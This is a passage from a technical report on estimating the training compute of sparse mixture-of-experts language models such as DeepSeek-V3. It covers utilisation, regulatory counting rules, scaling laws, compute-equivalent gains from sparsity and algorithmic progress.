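Epoch AI puts typical utilisation for large training runs at 30–50%, and Erben and colleagues put it at 20–60%. Within Epoch's range, the estimate for DeepSeek-V3 runs from 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP, depending on the utilisation and the peak performance assumed. At 60% of the 8-bit peak, the estimate exceeds the AI Act's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP, although the detailed operation count is about a third of the threshold.

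Neither peak is exactly right for this model, because DeepSeek ran most of the large matrix multiplications in 8-bit arithmetic but kept the attention operators, routers, embeddings and output layer at higher precision. In its documentation, Epoch AI tells estimators to use the peak for the training run's number format, which is ambiguous when a run mixes formats. The choice affects the hardware method but not an operation count, because Epoch counts an 8-bit operation the same as a 16-bit one.

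Using the 16-bit peak and 40% utilisation gives 3.8 × 10²⁴ FLOP, very close to the detailed count, but only because two errors cancel. The 16-bit peak is too low for a model that did most of its arithmetic in 8 bits, and 40% is too high for utilisation of the 8-bit peak.

A commenter in a LessWrong thread started by artemium made an estimate without the cancellation. They multiplied 2.8 million hours by an 8-bit peak of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second and an assumed 40% utilisation, which gives 5.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP. This is about 1.5 times the detailed count, even though the assumed peak is well below double the 16-bit figure.

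Even a rough hardware estimate shows that counting total parameters overstates training compute. To perform 6.0 × 10²⁵ FLOP in 2.664 million chip-hours, the chips would have had to run at more than six times their 16-bit peak, or three times their 8-bit peak, which is impossible at any utilisation. For a model with published chip-hours, this check takes one line of arithmetic and doesn't require knowing how the routing works.

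### What DeepSeek measured

Zhao and colleagues report two utilisation figures for DeepSeek-V3's training, 43.7% and 38.9%, both relative to the 16-bit peak. They differ in how they count attention. During training each token looks only at the tokens before it, so the model needs only half of the grid of token-to-token comparisons. The higher figure counts the whole grid, and the lower one counts only that half.

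The published speed can be used to check what these percentages include. The cluster processed 272.8 billion tokens a day, and at that rate 38.9% utilisation corresponds to 250 billion operations per token and 43.7% to 280 billion. The difference of about 30 billion is the unused half of the grid. Subtracting the other half as well leaves about 219 billion, or 6 × 36.5 billion, which is almost exactly what the simple formula gives for the active parameters without the input embedding.

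This suggests that the engineers calculated the utilisation by counting operations per token, multiplying by the token rate and dividing by the chips' peak throughput. If so, using 38.9% in the hardware formula reproduces the operation count of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP. The two methods provide independent checks on each other only when the utilisation comes from another source, such as a similar model or the chips' performance counters.

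The same measurements are 19% and 22% of the 8-bit peak. Both are well below the typical range for large runs, although some of the shortfall is unrelated to sparsity. Zhao and colleagues explain that the H800 adds up 8-bit products with limited precision, so their software had to move partial results to other parts of the chip for scaling and more precise addition, which takes time.

### Why sparse training can waste more of a chip's speed

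A dense model and a sparse model with the same number of active parameters need about the same arithmetic, but the sparse one needs more communication between chips. DeepSeek-V3's developers spread the 256 routed experts of each mixture-of-experts layer over 64 chips in 8 machines, with 4 experts on each chip. At each of these layers, every token's vector travels to the chips that hold its chosen experts, and the results travel back. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* puts the ratio of computation to communication at about 1:1. If the chips alternated between computing and communicating, they would spend about half their time moving data.

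DeepSeek reduced this communication overhead in two main ways. It scheduled chips to compute on one batch of tokens while exchanging data for another. It also restricted the router so that each token's experts sit on at most 4 of the 8 machines. Links inside a machine are about three times as fast as links between machines, so each token is sent once to each machine that holds its experts, then forwarded to the right chips over the faster internal links.

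Some of the loss remains. Zhao and colleagues report that up to 20 of the processing units on each chip handled communication rather than the model's arithmetic. In the 19.9-second training step they timed, chips spent 2.1 seconds waiting for work from other stages of the model. Dense models that divide their layers among groups of chips also lose time this way, so routing cannot account for all of the waiting.

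Uneven expert load also wastes chip time. Suppose each of 64 chips holds one expert, and one expert receives 50% more tokens than average. The other chips finish early and wait, so this part of the layer runs at most at two thirds of the speed it would reach with an even load. DeepSeek-V3's router adjusts for load throughout training, which should keep this loss small.

Earlier designs such as Google's Switch Transformer handled uneven load by giving every expert a fixed number of slots, somewhat above the average number of tokens. The chip fills empty slots with padding and processes them anyway. If the number of slots is 25% above the average, at least a fifth of the expert arithmetic is done on padding. Tokens that arrive after an expert's slots are full skip that expert, so the formula slightly overstates the useful operations. DeepSeek-V3 did not drop tokens in this way.

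Epoch AI's database records utilisation in two fields, one for operations that contribute to the model and another for the throughput the hardware achieved, whether or not the work affected the model. Arithmetic on padding raises only the second, as does recomputing intermediate results that a chip discarded to save memory. A compute estimate for a sparse model that uses the second figure will therefore include operations that did not contribute to the model.

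All of these effects lower utilisation, so applying a dense model's utilisation figure to a sparse model tends to overestimate its compute. For example, assuming 40% of the 8-bit peak gives an estimate of 7.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3, about twice the detailed count. Estimators usually have to borrow a figure, because only 63 of the 3,731 models in Epoch AI's database have a recorded figure for useful utilisation, and 25 have one for hardware throughput.

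The penalty for sparsity alone is harder to establish. Measured against the 16-bit peak, DeepSeek-V3's 38.9% is slightly below the 42% that Epoch records for Llama 2 70B. This comparison favors DeepSeek-V3 because it did most of its arithmetic in a faster format. However, it was trained on H800s, which have slower links between chips than the standard H100. NVIDIA reduced the links' bandwidth from 900 to 400 gigabytes per second to comply with regulations. A sparse model trained on unrestricted chips might lose less.

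Software also affects utilisation. The PyTorch project, which maintains a widely used open-source training framework, made pre-training of DeepSeek-V3 up to 41% faster on NVIDIA's newer B200 chips by combining an 8-bit format with faster communication between experts. The model's size and the number of experts used per token did not change. The same number of operations finished in less time, so utilisation, measured against a fixed peak, rose by up to 41%. A utilisation figure therefore applies to a particular combination of model, chip and software, and even a figure from another sparse model may be a poor estimate.

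Epoch AI assumed a lower utilization range of 15–35% for pre-training when it estimated the cost of final training runs for developers including the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai. Applied to DeepSeek-V3 with the 8-bit peak, this range gives 2.8 × 10²⁴ to 6.6 × 10²⁴ FLOP, which includes the detailed count.

These errors are small compared with the error from using total parameters. Epoch AI generally treats a utilisation guess between 30% and 50% as compatible with its "Confident" grade, which allows an error of a factor of 3. For DeepSeek-V3, the highest estimate from that range is 2.6 times the detailed count. The count from total parameters is 16 times too high, which exceeds even the factor of 10 allowed by the "Likely" grade.

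### Reading compute off benchmark scores

The developers of many leading models disclose neither the models' architecture nor the chip-hours used to train them. Epoch AI estimates the training compute of such a model from its scores on many benchmarks. For each benchmark, it fits an S-shaped curve of score against training compute, using models whose compute is known. It then uses each curve to find the compute that typically produces the model's score, and combines the estimates.

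Scores are an unreliable guide to a sparse model's training compute because they also depend on other things. Suppose a curve relating score to training compute is fitted to dense models, and a sparse model trained with 10²⁵ FLOP matches the score of a dense model trained with 4 × 10²⁵. The curve assigns the sparse model 4 × 10²⁵ FLOP. This is its effective compute, the amount a dense model would have needed, but the database column is meant to record the operations the chips performed. The estimate is too high by a factor equal to the sparse model's compute-equivalent gain, multiplied by the gain from any other improvements the reference models lack.

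Zhao and colleagues describe mixture-of-experts models as matching or beating dense ones with an order of magnitude less computation. If DeepSeek-V3 scored the same as Llama 3.1 405B, a curve fitted to dense models would put its training compute at about 3.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP, ten times the detailed count. Sparsity explains only part of that gap, since better training data and other changes also contributed, but the database entry would still be ten times too high.

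A reference group that contains both dense and sparse models at their true compute creates errors in both directions. The curve runs somewhere between the two kinds, so it overstates the compute of a new sparse model and understates that of a new dense one. An estimator usually doesn't know which kind a closed model is.

Epoch AI recommends restricting the reference group to models of similar algorithmic efficiency. For leading language models of 2024, it used only reference models at least about as efficient as the Llama 3 family. It checks the fit by holding out some of the benchmark results, and it combines the estimate with any other information about the developer's computing resources. It also advises leaving such estimates out of any study of how compute relates to benchmark scores, since they would make the relationship look stronger than it is. The database records the estimation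 method so that users can filter these estimates out.

Restricting the reference group helps most, because a model should be compared with others that turn compute into performance at about the same rate. But a closed model's rate is unknown, and the Llama 3 family is dense, so a floor set at its level excludes older, less efficient models but doesn't ensure that the rest are as efficient as the newest sparse models. Holding out benchmarks tests whether the scores agree with one another. If the model's efficiency raises all its scores, the benchmarks will agree on the same inflated compute estimate. Independent evidence on chips and running time is most likely to catch this error, but it is often missing for the models that need the method.

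### Guidance on measuring compute

Developers and regulators also need rules for counting training compute, because a threshold is unclear without them. Erben and colleagues wrote such rules to inform the AI Act, though the Commission has not adopted their study as its position. Their parameter-based method counts only the parameters that are active in a forward pass, and an annex with model guidance repeats this instruction for mixture-of-experts models.

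The study distinguishes mixture-of-experts sparsity from a finer kind, in which a developer sets individual weights to zero in a regular pattern that some chips can exploit. Chip-hours already exclude the work that routing avoids, because an idle expert takes up no computing time. For the finer kind, the estimator has to use the chip's higher peak speed on such patterns. The two are easy to confuse because both are called "sparse", and using the higher peak for an ordinary mixture-of-experts model would overstate its compute.

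One formula in the annex can also be misread. For training in which some weights stay frozen, it gives compute as (2 × active parameters + 4 × total parameters) × tokens. A frozen weight needs 4 operations per token rather than 6, so "active" here has to mean weights that training can change. But the same paragraph of the annex also uses "active" for the weights that a token passes through. A reader who applied that second meaning to DeepSeek-V3, which has 37 billion active parameters out of 671 billion, would get 4.1 × 10²⁵ FLOP, over 12 times the result from counting active parameters alone.

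For regulatory use, Erben and colleagues mainly recommend the hardware method because it is simple, works for any training technique and doesn't require developers to reveal their architecture or dataset size. When a chip uses several number formats, they propose using its peak performance for the smallest format, and accept that this may overstate the total. For a sparse model trained largely in 8-bit arithmetic, this gives a high estimate unless the developer also supplies a utilisation rate measured against the same peak. The annex does call for utilisation rates that reflect actual use.

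The study also recommends that developers report both estimates, so that a large gap between them can prompt questions, and suggests using their harmonic mean as the final figure. The harmonic mean is the reciprocal of the average of the reciprocals, and is never more than twice the smaller estimate. If a developer mistakenly counted DeepSeek-V3's total parameters instead of its active ones, but had a sound hardware estimate of 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the harmonic mean would be 7.0 × 10²⁴, whereas an ordinary average would be 3.2 × 10²⁵. The drawback is that if one estimate is much too low, the result will be too low as well. Estimates of 4 × 10²⁴ and 2 × 10²⁵ combine to 6.7 × 10²⁴, even if the larger one is correct.

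They suggest that regulators look for under-reporting by investigating models that perform unusually well for their declared compute. This check is less reliable for sparse models, because a correctly reported one would also stand out if most of the comparison models were dense. It could still be useful if regulators also knew how many parameters were active.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, gives its view on measuring training compute in an *Issue Brief*. The brief counts every operation equally regardless of precision, as Epoch and the Joint Research Centre study do, and excludes recomputation done to save memory. It accepts both operation counting and the hardware approach, but describes operation counting as more precise and often preferable.

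The brief describes the hardware approach as chip-days multiplied by the chip's peak speed, without mentioning utilisation. Applied as written, this gives 9.5 × 10²⁴ FLOP for DeepSeek-V3's main run with the 16-bit peak (2.6 times the detailed count) and 1.9 × 10²⁵ FLOP with the 8-bit peak (5.1 times). These figures are acceptable as upper bounds for an initial assessment, one of the uses the Frontier Model Forum has in mind, but not as final figures.

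The Forum would also allow approximations that together change the total by less than 5%, and gives the routers of mixture-of-experts models as an example of what developers may leave out. In DeepSeek-V3 the routers make up only about 0.3% of the active weights. However, comparisons between tokens account for about 12% of the operations, and the formula of 6 × active parameters × tokens omits them, so it does not meet the Forum's standard for this model. Erben and colleagues regard the formula as good enough in most cases, and recommend a more detailed calculation when the hardware estimate differs greatly from its result. They also suggest that regulators allow a margin of error, which the Commission's guidelines do.

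The two sets of guidance differ most over models assembled from others. Suppose a developer trains ten models with 10²⁵ FLOP each and uses them as the starting experts of one mixture-of-experts model. Erben and colleagues would count only the largest contribution, 10²⁵ FLOP, arguing that combining models mostly reuses abilities they already have. They acknowledge that developers could exploit this to hide compute. Under the Frontier Model Forum's principles, all the computation counts if the developer then trains the combined model further, for a total of at least 10²⁶ FLOP.

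The Joint Research Centre study is inconsistent about models built from existing ones. Its annex adds up the compute of separately trained components when a developer combines them into a model that handles text and images, and the distinct compute of models whose weights a developer merges. It treats a mixture of experts built from existing models more leniently, without a clear reason. This inconsistency doesn't affect a model like DeepSeek-V3, whose experts all began training together.

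## How much dense-model compute is a sparse model's compute worth?

A sparse model usually predicts text better than a dense model that took the same number of operations to train. Its compute-equivalent gain is a dense model's training compute divided by the sparse model's when both reach the same loss, the measure of prediction error that training reduces. *Towards Greater Leverage* (Tian, Chen and colleagues, 2025) calls this ratio "efficiency leverage". A gain of 4 means that the sparse model reached the same loss with a quarter of the operations.

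### Finding the dense equivalent

A dense model will rarely land on exactly the same score as a given sparse model, so researchers train several dense models of different sizes and estimate what one in between would have cost. Artetxe, Bhosale and colleagues (2021), in *Efficient Large Scale Language Modeling with Mixtures of Experts*, trained six dense models with 125 million to 13 billion parameters and four sparse ones with 15 billion to 1.1 trillion total parameters. Every model trained on 300 billion tokens. For a sparse model with score *t*, they took the dense models that scored just below it (*t*₁) and just above it (*t*₂), and interpolated between their training compute, *c*₁ and *c*₂, on a logarithmic scale:

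dense compute = *c*₁ × (*c*₂ ÷ *c*₁)^*r*, where *r* = (*t* − *t*₁) ÷ (*t*₂ − *t*₁)

Take their sparse model with 207 billion total parameters, which used 4.53 × 10²¹ FLOP and averaged 70.7% on six tests of common sense and reading. The dense model with 2.7 billion parameters scored 69.6% with 7.08 × 10²¹ FLOP, and the one with 6.7 billion scored 72.2% with 17.12 × 10²¹. So *r* is 1.1 ÷ 2.6, or 0.42, and the dense compute for 70.7% is 7.08 × (17.12 ÷ 7.08)^0.42 ≈ 10.3, in units of 10²¹ FLOP. Dividing by 4.53 gives a gain of 2.3. The same calculation for all four sparse models gives:

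| Sparse model (total parameters) | Compute (10²¹ FLOP) | Average accuracy | Dense compute for the same accuracy (10²¹ FLOP) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 billion | 0.43 | 62.4% | 1.5 | 3.6 |
| 52 billion | 1.30 | 68.2% | 5.0 | 3.9 |
| 207 billion | 4.53 | 70.7% | 10.3 | 2.3 |
| 1.1 trillion | 22.27 | 75.0% | more than 32.7 | more than 1.5 |

The last row is only a lower bound because the largest sparse model beat every dense model in the study. In general, the method can only measure gains up to the size of the largest dense model anyone has trained, and sparse models are most attractive where dense ones are too expensive.

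Artetxe and colleagues report that their sparse models predicted text as well as dense models trained with about 4 times as much compute, when the dense models took 2 to 6 × 10²¹ FLOP. The advantage fell to about 2 times for dense models that took around 30 × 10²¹ FLOP.

### Effective parameter count

Clark, de las Casas and colleagues (2022), in *Unified Scaling Laws for Routed Language Models*, replaced interpolation with a formula. They trained 168 models at six sizes, from 15 million to 1.3 billion active parameters, with up to 512 experts and three different routing methods. In the sparse models, every other feed-forward layer had experts and each token used one expert per layer. Every model trained on 130 billion tokens. They then fitted the loss *L* to the number of active parameters *N* and the number of experts *E*:

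log *L* = *a* log *N* + *b* log *E* + *c* log *N* log *E* + *d*

With one expert, log *E* is zero, and the formula becomes the usual scaling law for dense models, in which loss falls by a fixed proportion each time the model doubles in size. The coefficient *b* measures how much extra experts help, and *c* measures how that help changes as the model grows. (A fuller version replaces *E* with an adjusted number that levels off when there are very many experts.)

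The effective parameter count is the size of the dense model that would have the same loss. Writing it as *N*ₑ and setting the two losses equal gives

*a* log *N*ₑ = *a* log *N* + (*b* + *c* log *N*) log *E*

which rearranges to

*N*ₑ = *N* × *E*^*s*, where *s* = (*b* + *c* log *N*) ÷ *a*

Clark and colleagues' coefficients for the routing method that scaled best are *a* = −0.081, *b* = −0.092 and *c* = 0.008, with base-10 logarithms. For a model with 110 million active parameters and 32 experts, log *N* is 8.04, so *s* is (−0.092 + 0.064) ÷ −0.081, or about 0.34. Since 32^0.34 is about 3.3, the effective parameter count is about 3.3 × 110 million, or 360 million. Clark and colleagues give 370 million, and the small difference is probably due to rounding in the published coefficients.

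If the feed-forward layers hold two thirds of a dense model's weights, and half of those layers have 32 experts, the model stores about 1.2 billion parameters. Its effective count of 370 million is well below that total but well above its active count of about 110 million. Every model in the study trained on the same number of tokens, so the ratio of effective to active parameters is also the ratio of training compute. A dense model would therefore need about 3.4 times the training compute to match the sparse model's performance.

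The formula predicts different gains for other sizes and numbers of experts:

| Active parameters | 4 experts | 32 experts | 128 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 million | 1.8 | 4.4 | 7.9 |
| 110 million | 1.6 | 3.3 | 5.2 |
| 1.3 billion | 1.4 | 2.3 | 3.1 |

Converting a sparse model's compute into dense-model compute magnifies small errors in loss. In Clark and colleagues' dense models, loss is proportional to *N*^−0.078, where *N* is model size, so doubling the size reduces the loss by only about 5%. Conversely, a 1% error in a sparse model's loss changes its dense equivalent by about 14%, and a 5% error almost doubles it. Differences in data or tuning that barely change the loss can therefore change the estimated gain from sparsity considerably.

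### The speed-up of about 7 in Switch Transformers

The best-known figure comes from *Switch Transformers* (Fedus, Zoph and Shazeer, 2021). The paper started from T5-Base, a dense Google model with 223 million parameters, and replaced every other feed-forward layer with a set of experts. Each token used only one expert, so adding experts left the compute per token about the same. With 64 experts, the sparse model needed 60,000 training steps to reach the quality that T5-Base reached after 450,000, 7.5 times fewer. On the same 32 processor cores, it took about a seventh of the time.

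The comparison held the arithmetic per token, the hardware and the training data constant and let the number of steps vary, so the whole gain is a saving in tokens. A small dense model improves very slowly late in a long training run, so it needs many more steps to close even a modest gap in quality.

A developer who wanted that quality from a dense model would have trained a larger one for less time. Fedus and colleagues made this comparison too, using T5-Large, which has 739 million parameters and does 3.5 times as much arithmetic per token as the sparse model. The speed-up over T5-Large was 2.5, down from 7. The sparse model was the same in both comparisons, so the difference comes entirely from the choice of baseline. For their largest models, which reach a trillion parameters or more, they report a speed-up of 4 over T5-XXL, the largest T5 model they used as a baseline.

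### A matched pair from 2025

Tian and colleagues at Ant Group trained over 300 models to learn how a sparse model's design affects its gain, then trained one sparse and one dense model to test their predictions. The sparse model, Ling-mini-beta, has 17.5 billion total and 0.855 billion active parameters. Each token uses 12 of the 384 routed experts in a layer, plus a shared one. The dense model has 6.1 billion parameters. Both trained on the same trillion tokens, so the dense model used roughly 7.1 times as much compute, based on the ratio of active parameters.

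The dense model learned faster at first, but by the last 100 billion tokens the two models' losses differed by less than 0.01. The sparse model averaged 45.5 on a broad set of benchmarks and the dense one 44.0, but the gaps on some individual benchmarks were much larger. The dense model led by 48.0 to 35.7 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, while the sparse model led by 51.8 to 35.4 on the coding test HumanEval-Plus.

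This is a cleaner test than most, since the data and the number of tokens are the same and the researchers tuned the learning rate and batch size separately for each model. But it is a single pair, and another dense model might have reached the same loss with less compute. Tian and colleagues also fitted a rule for dividing a compute budget between model size and tokens. Extrapolated to the budget of the 6.1-billion-parameter model, the rule gives a dense model about five times as large, trained on around 200 billion tokens. By the same rule, the sparse model also seems to have been trained on far more tokens than was optimal, so it is hard to say whether a pair of ideally sized models would show a larger or smaller gain.

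Tian and colleagues report compute for the forward pass only, so their 10²² FLOP is about 3 × 10²² by the usual formula, which includes the backward pass. The difference doesn't affect the gain, but it matters when comparing their results with those of other studies. By the usual formula, the dense model took about 3.7 × 10²² FLOP and the sparse one about 5 × 10²¹.

An older comparison they cite gives a smaller gain. DeepSeekMoE, with 16 billion total and 2.8 billion active parameters, performed about as well as a dense model with 7 billion parameters. That is a 2.5-fold gain if both were trained on the same number of tokens.

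### Does the gain shrink as models grow?

In the formula of Clark and colleagues, the positive coefficient *c* means that extra experts help less as the model grows. With 32 experts, the predicted gain falls from 4.4 at 15 million active parameters to 2.3 at 1.3 billion. If this trend continues, routing gives no benefit beyond a certain size, which they estimate at 937 billion active parameters for the best routing method and at 85 and 83 billion for the other two.

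The cutoffs are very uncertain. Each is the size at which *b* + *c* log *N* reaches zero, which is 10 to the power of −*b* ÷ *c*, so a tiny change in either coefficient moves it by a large factor. Clark and colleagues note that changing *b* by 0.01 for one routing method would lower its cutoff from 85 billion to 9 billion. They also trained one sparse model with 7 billion active parameters, over five times the largest size in their main set, and it still clearly beat a dense model of the same size. They regard the cutoffs as valid only for models trained on 130 billion tokens and expect them to rise with more training.

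The number of training tokens matters more for a sparse model because each expert sees only some of them. Clark and colleagues trained their models on 130 billion tokens, so with 512 experts and one expert per token, an expert processed about 250 million. When they trained their smallest models on four times as many tokens, the loss fell by 0.05 for the dense model and by 0.07 for the model with 512 experts. The sparse model improved more, so the original number of tokens was probably limiting its performance.

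Later studies let the number of training tokens vary. *Towards a Comprehensive Scaling Law of Mixture-of-Experts* (2025) compares six scaling laws for sparse models, including its own, and Clark and colleagues' law is the only one that leaves out the amount of training data.

Krajewski, Ludziejewski and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fine-Grained Mixture of Experts*, varied the number of active parameters, the number of tokens and the granularity *G*, which is how many times narrower an expert is than an ordinary feed-forward layer. Their fitted formula is

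loss = *c* + (*g* ÷ *G*^γ + *a*) ÷ *N*^α + *b* ÷ *D*^β

where *N* is the number of active parameters, *D* is the number of tokens and the other letters are constants. Using more and smaller experts reduces the middle term, which depends on model size, and leaves the last term, which depends on data, unchanged. When there are few tokens, the last term makes up much of the loss and the benefit of a better architecture is hard to see. When there are many, the middle term matters more and the benefit is larger. So the formula gives a reason why an experiment with a fixed, limited number of tokens would understate the gain for large models.

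According to Tian and colleagues, this study found that an equivalent dense model would need more than 10 times the compute, while their own gains were usually below 10 times. They attribute the difference partly to this study's sparser models, which used 1 in 64 experts per token instead of 1 in 32, and partly to its use of the same training settings at every scale. The two studies also disagree about very small experts. The formula above implies that smaller experts always reduce the loss, but Tian and colleagues found a best size below which the loss rose again. Krajewski and colleagues did find a practical limit, because routing overhead outweighed the benefit of going from *G* = 8 to *G* = 16 in one of their comparisons.

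Tian and colleagues argue most directly against the finding that the gain shrinks. They chose the number of training tokens separately for each architecture and compute budget. At a budget of 10²⁰ FLOP (by their count), their rule gives the best sparse model about a third less compute per token than the best dense one, and about 50% more tokens. A sparse model trained on the same number of tokens as a dense one is therefore likely to be undertrained. When they chose token counts this way, the gain grew with compute at every level of sparsity they tested. By their fitted coefficients, a model that uses about 3% of its experts gains roughly another 25–30% for each tenfold increase in compute.

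Differences in training compute cannot explain why the two studies disagree. Clark and colleagues' models took between about 10¹⁹ and 10²¹ FLOP to train, and Tian and colleagues' main experiments cover nearly the same range once the backward pass is included. The disagreement must come from the studies' designs. The most likely cause is the number of tokens, though the studies also differ in routing method, expert size and tuning.

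A comparison at larger scale also supports the view that the older, larger experts were undertrained. Artetxe and colleagues found a gain of about 2 against dense models that took around 3 × 10²² FLOP, while Tian and colleagues found a gain of 7 against a dense model that took 3.7 × 10²² FLOP. In Artetxe and colleagues' largest sparse model, 16 layers have 512 experts each, and each expert has about 134 million weights. Each token used 2 experts per layer, so an expert processed about 1.2 billion tokens. An expert in Ling-mini-beta has only about 2.3 million weights but processed about 31 billion tokens. The two designs differ in so many ways that the comparison does not show how much each difference contributed to the larger gain.

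*Joint MoE Scaling Laws* (Ludziejewski, Pióro and colleagues, 2025) fits dense and sparse models with a single law that covers varying numbers of active parameters, tokens and experts. It draws on over 280 experiments with up to 2.7 billion active and 5 billion total parameters. The next part of this section covers its main finding, which concerns memory. The study is useful for the dispute over scale because it varies the number of tokens, but its largest model has less than a hundredth as many total parameters as DeepSeek-V3.

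The most recent contribution is mainly theoretical. Zoubeirou a Mayaki (2026), in *Generalization and Scaling Laws for Mixture-of-Experts Transformers*, derives an upper limit on the error of a sparse model, made up of three terms:

- one that falls as active parameters increase, because a larger model can represent the target more closely
- one that rises with active parameters and falls with the number of training samples *n*, because a larger model needs more data
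- one for routing, proportional to *k* log(*eM* ÷ *k*) ÷ *n*, where the model has *M* experts per layer and uses *k* for each token

As active parameters increase, this upper limit on error falls at the same rate as it does for a dense model. The routing term depends on the number of experts only through a logarithm. If real models behaved like the limit, sparsity would change the error by roughly the same factor at any scale. But an upper limit does not show how well a typical model performs.

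Zoubeirou a Mayaki's own experiments differ from the theory. With 4 experts per token, increasing the number of experts from 16 to 64 raises the theory's routing term by more than half, but in the experiments it reduced the loss from 2.73 to 2.37. Zoubeirou a Mayaki attributes this to experts specialising in particular kinds of input, which the worst-case theory does not capture. The experiments used at most 800,000 training tokens, about 160,000 times fewer than Clark and colleagues used, so they are little help in predicting the gain for large models.

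On balance, later work weakens the claim that sparse models lose their advantage at scale. That claim rests on experiments that trained every model on the same number of tokens, and experiments without this restriction found a stable or growing advantage. But the evidence that the advantage grows at large scale is limited, because it comes mostly from small models and one pair of larger models.

The gain is very uncertain for current models. For a model with DeepSeek-V3's size and sparsity, Clark and colleagues' simplified formula gives about 1.4, while extrapolating Tian and colleagues' growth rate from their gain of 7 gives about 11. Nobody has published a dense counterpart to DeepSeek-V3, trained on the same data, to test these estimates against.

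### Tasks, time and memory

The gain also depends on what the models are tested on. Clark and colleagues' example model has 110 million active parameters and 32 experts. On text like its training data, its effective parameter count is 370 million, a gain of 3.4. On LAMBADA, a test of predicting the last word of a passage, the count is 284 million, a gain of 2.6. On the Pile, a collection of text from 22 sources, it is 535 million, a gain of 4.9.

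Artetxe and colleagues found larger differences in the opposite direction. Their sparse models matched dense models that had used 8 to 16 times as much compute on text like the training data, but only 2 to 4 times as much on the Pile. Within the Pile, the gain was largest on text close to the training data, such as general web pages. On a set of mathematics problems, the largest sparse model had almost no advantage, with a perplexity of 7.63 against 7.66 for its dense counterpart. An estimate based on training loss alone could therefore overstate a sparse model's advantage on unfamiliar tasks.

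A sparse model's advantage can disappear when developers fine-tune it, or train it further on a specific task. Artetxe and colleagues fine-tuned dense and sparse models on eight datasets using the same procedure. On HellaSwag, a test of choosing a sensible continuation, their dense model with 1.3 billion parameters improved from 58.4% to 74.1%, while their sparse model with 207 billion total parameters fell from 70.5% to 42.2%. They suggest that a procedure designed for sparse models might do better. Fedus and colleagues got good results from fine-tuning after they increased dropout (randomly switching off parts of a network during training to prevent it from memorising examples) inside the experts. On SuperGLUE, a set of language-understanding tests, their sparse version of T5-Base scored 79.5, against 75.1 for the original.

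All the gains so far compare operations. A developer who pays for chips by the hour cares more about time, and the two can differ considerably. Fedus and colleagues recorded how long several models took to reach a fixed quality on the same 32 cores:

| Model | Examples per second | Hours to reach the target |
|---|---|---|
| T5-Large (dense) | 470 | 131.1 |
| Switch-Base, 128 experts | 1,000 | 62.8 |

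Multiplying speed by time shows that the two models needed almost the same number of examples. T5-Large does 3.5 times as much arithmetic on each example, so the sparse model's gain is about 3.4 times in operations. The gain is only 2.1 times in hours because the sparse model ran more slowly than its arithmetic would suggest. T5-Base, which does the same work per token as the sparse model, processed 1,600 examples per second. Tian and colleagues acknowledge the same limitation in their own work, which counts only theoretical operations and leaves out hardware and communication overhead.

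At equal memory, a dense model usually performs better than a sparse one. Ling-mini-beta has 2.9 times as many parameters as the dense model it matched, so it needs about 2.9 times as much memory in the same number format. Krajewski and colleagues assume that a sparse model is unlikely to beat a dense one with the same total parameters, because the dense model uses all of them on every token.

Ludziejewski and colleagues nevertheless found that sparse models can be more memory-efficient than dense ones. The two positions are compatible because they rest on different comparisons. A dense model with the same total size does much more arithmetic per token, so it should perform better if both models train on the same number of tokens. With the same compute budget, the sparse model can train on many more tokens, which may make up for its idle weights.

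### A range to work with

A gain of 2 to 7 is a reasonable range for a sparse model with at least ten times as many total as active parameters. Accounts of algorithmic progress use the same two figures, 2 as a bound and 7 as an estimate. The upper end suits models with many small experts trained on a trillion tokens or more, such as Ling-mini-beta. The lower end suits models like those of 2021, which had very large experts and were trained on fewer tokens. An analyst who needs a single number and knows nothing about the design can reasonably use about 4, which is close to the geometric mean of 2 and 7 and to Artetxe and colleagues' result at modest compute budgets.

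The range is for training operations, so an estimate of time or cost should use a lower figure. The dense baseline must have the same training data and equally careful tuning, and must be large enough that a sensible developer would have chosen it for that level of quality. Otherwise the gain will include the benefit of better data or reflect a weak baseline, as in the comparison with T5-Base. The range is for general text. The gain may be higher on text similar to the training data and lower on specialised tasks.

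A less sparse model should get a smaller gain. Mixtral 8x7B has only 3.6 times as many total parameters as active ones. For that ratio, Clark and colleagues' formula gives a gain of 1.7 to 2.1 for models with 110 million to 1.3 billion active parameters, but Mixtral has ten times as many active parameters as the top of that range.

The direct evidence covers dense models trained with up to about 4 × 10²² FLOP, around a hundredth of DeepSeek-V3's compute. Estimates for larger models require extrapolation and should use a wider range of multipliers, about 1.4 to 11, which are the results of the two fitted laws. For DeepSeek-V3's 3.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP, the narrower range gives a dense equivalent of 7 × 10²⁴ to 2.6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, and the wider one gives 5 × 10²⁴ to 4 × 10²⁵.

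## How much measured algorithmic progress comes from sparse models?

A gain of 2 to 7 describes a single change in architecture. Forecasters usually want the yearly rate at which all improvements in method together lower the compute needed for a given performance. Sparse models are one source of that progress, alongside better data, optimisers and forms of attention. Their share of the measured rate depends on the period and on whether the dataset used to measure it included any sparse models.

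### From a trend to effective compute

The most direct way to measure algorithmic progress is to compare the training compute of earlier and later models that reached the same performance. In *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024) found that the compute used to reach roughly GPT-2's performance halved every 5.9 months. The halving time was 6.9 months with Gopher as the reference model and 14.9 months with Megatron-LM. Because the halving time depended so much on the reference model, and few later models had both similar performance and known compute, they preferred a formula that uses all the models at once.

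They fitted the formula to 231 language models published between 2012 and 2023, with scores on three standard collections of text. In simplified form it is

loss = *A* ÷ (*N* × exp(*gY*))^α + *B* ÷ (*D* × exp(*hY*))^β

where *N* is the number of parameters, *D* is the size of the training dataset and *Y* is the number of years since a reference date. The first bracket is the effective model size and the second is the effective amount of data. If a 2022 model predicts text better than a 2016 model with the same *N* and *D*, the fit attributes the difference to the growth rates *g* and *h*. Since training compute is about 6 × *N* × *D*, effective compute grows at the rate *g* + *h* even when physical compute stays the same.

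The central estimates imply that *g* is about 0.06 and *h* about 0.9, so effective compute grows by a factor of exp(0.96), or about 2.6, each year. Nearly all of this growth is on the data side, but the split is unreliable because neither yearly trend is statistically significant. The sum of the two trends is better determined. Ho and colleagues' main estimate is that the compute needed for a given performance halves every 8.4 months (95% confidence interval 4.5 to 14.3 months), which is a 2.7-fold improvement each year (range 1.8 to 6.3).

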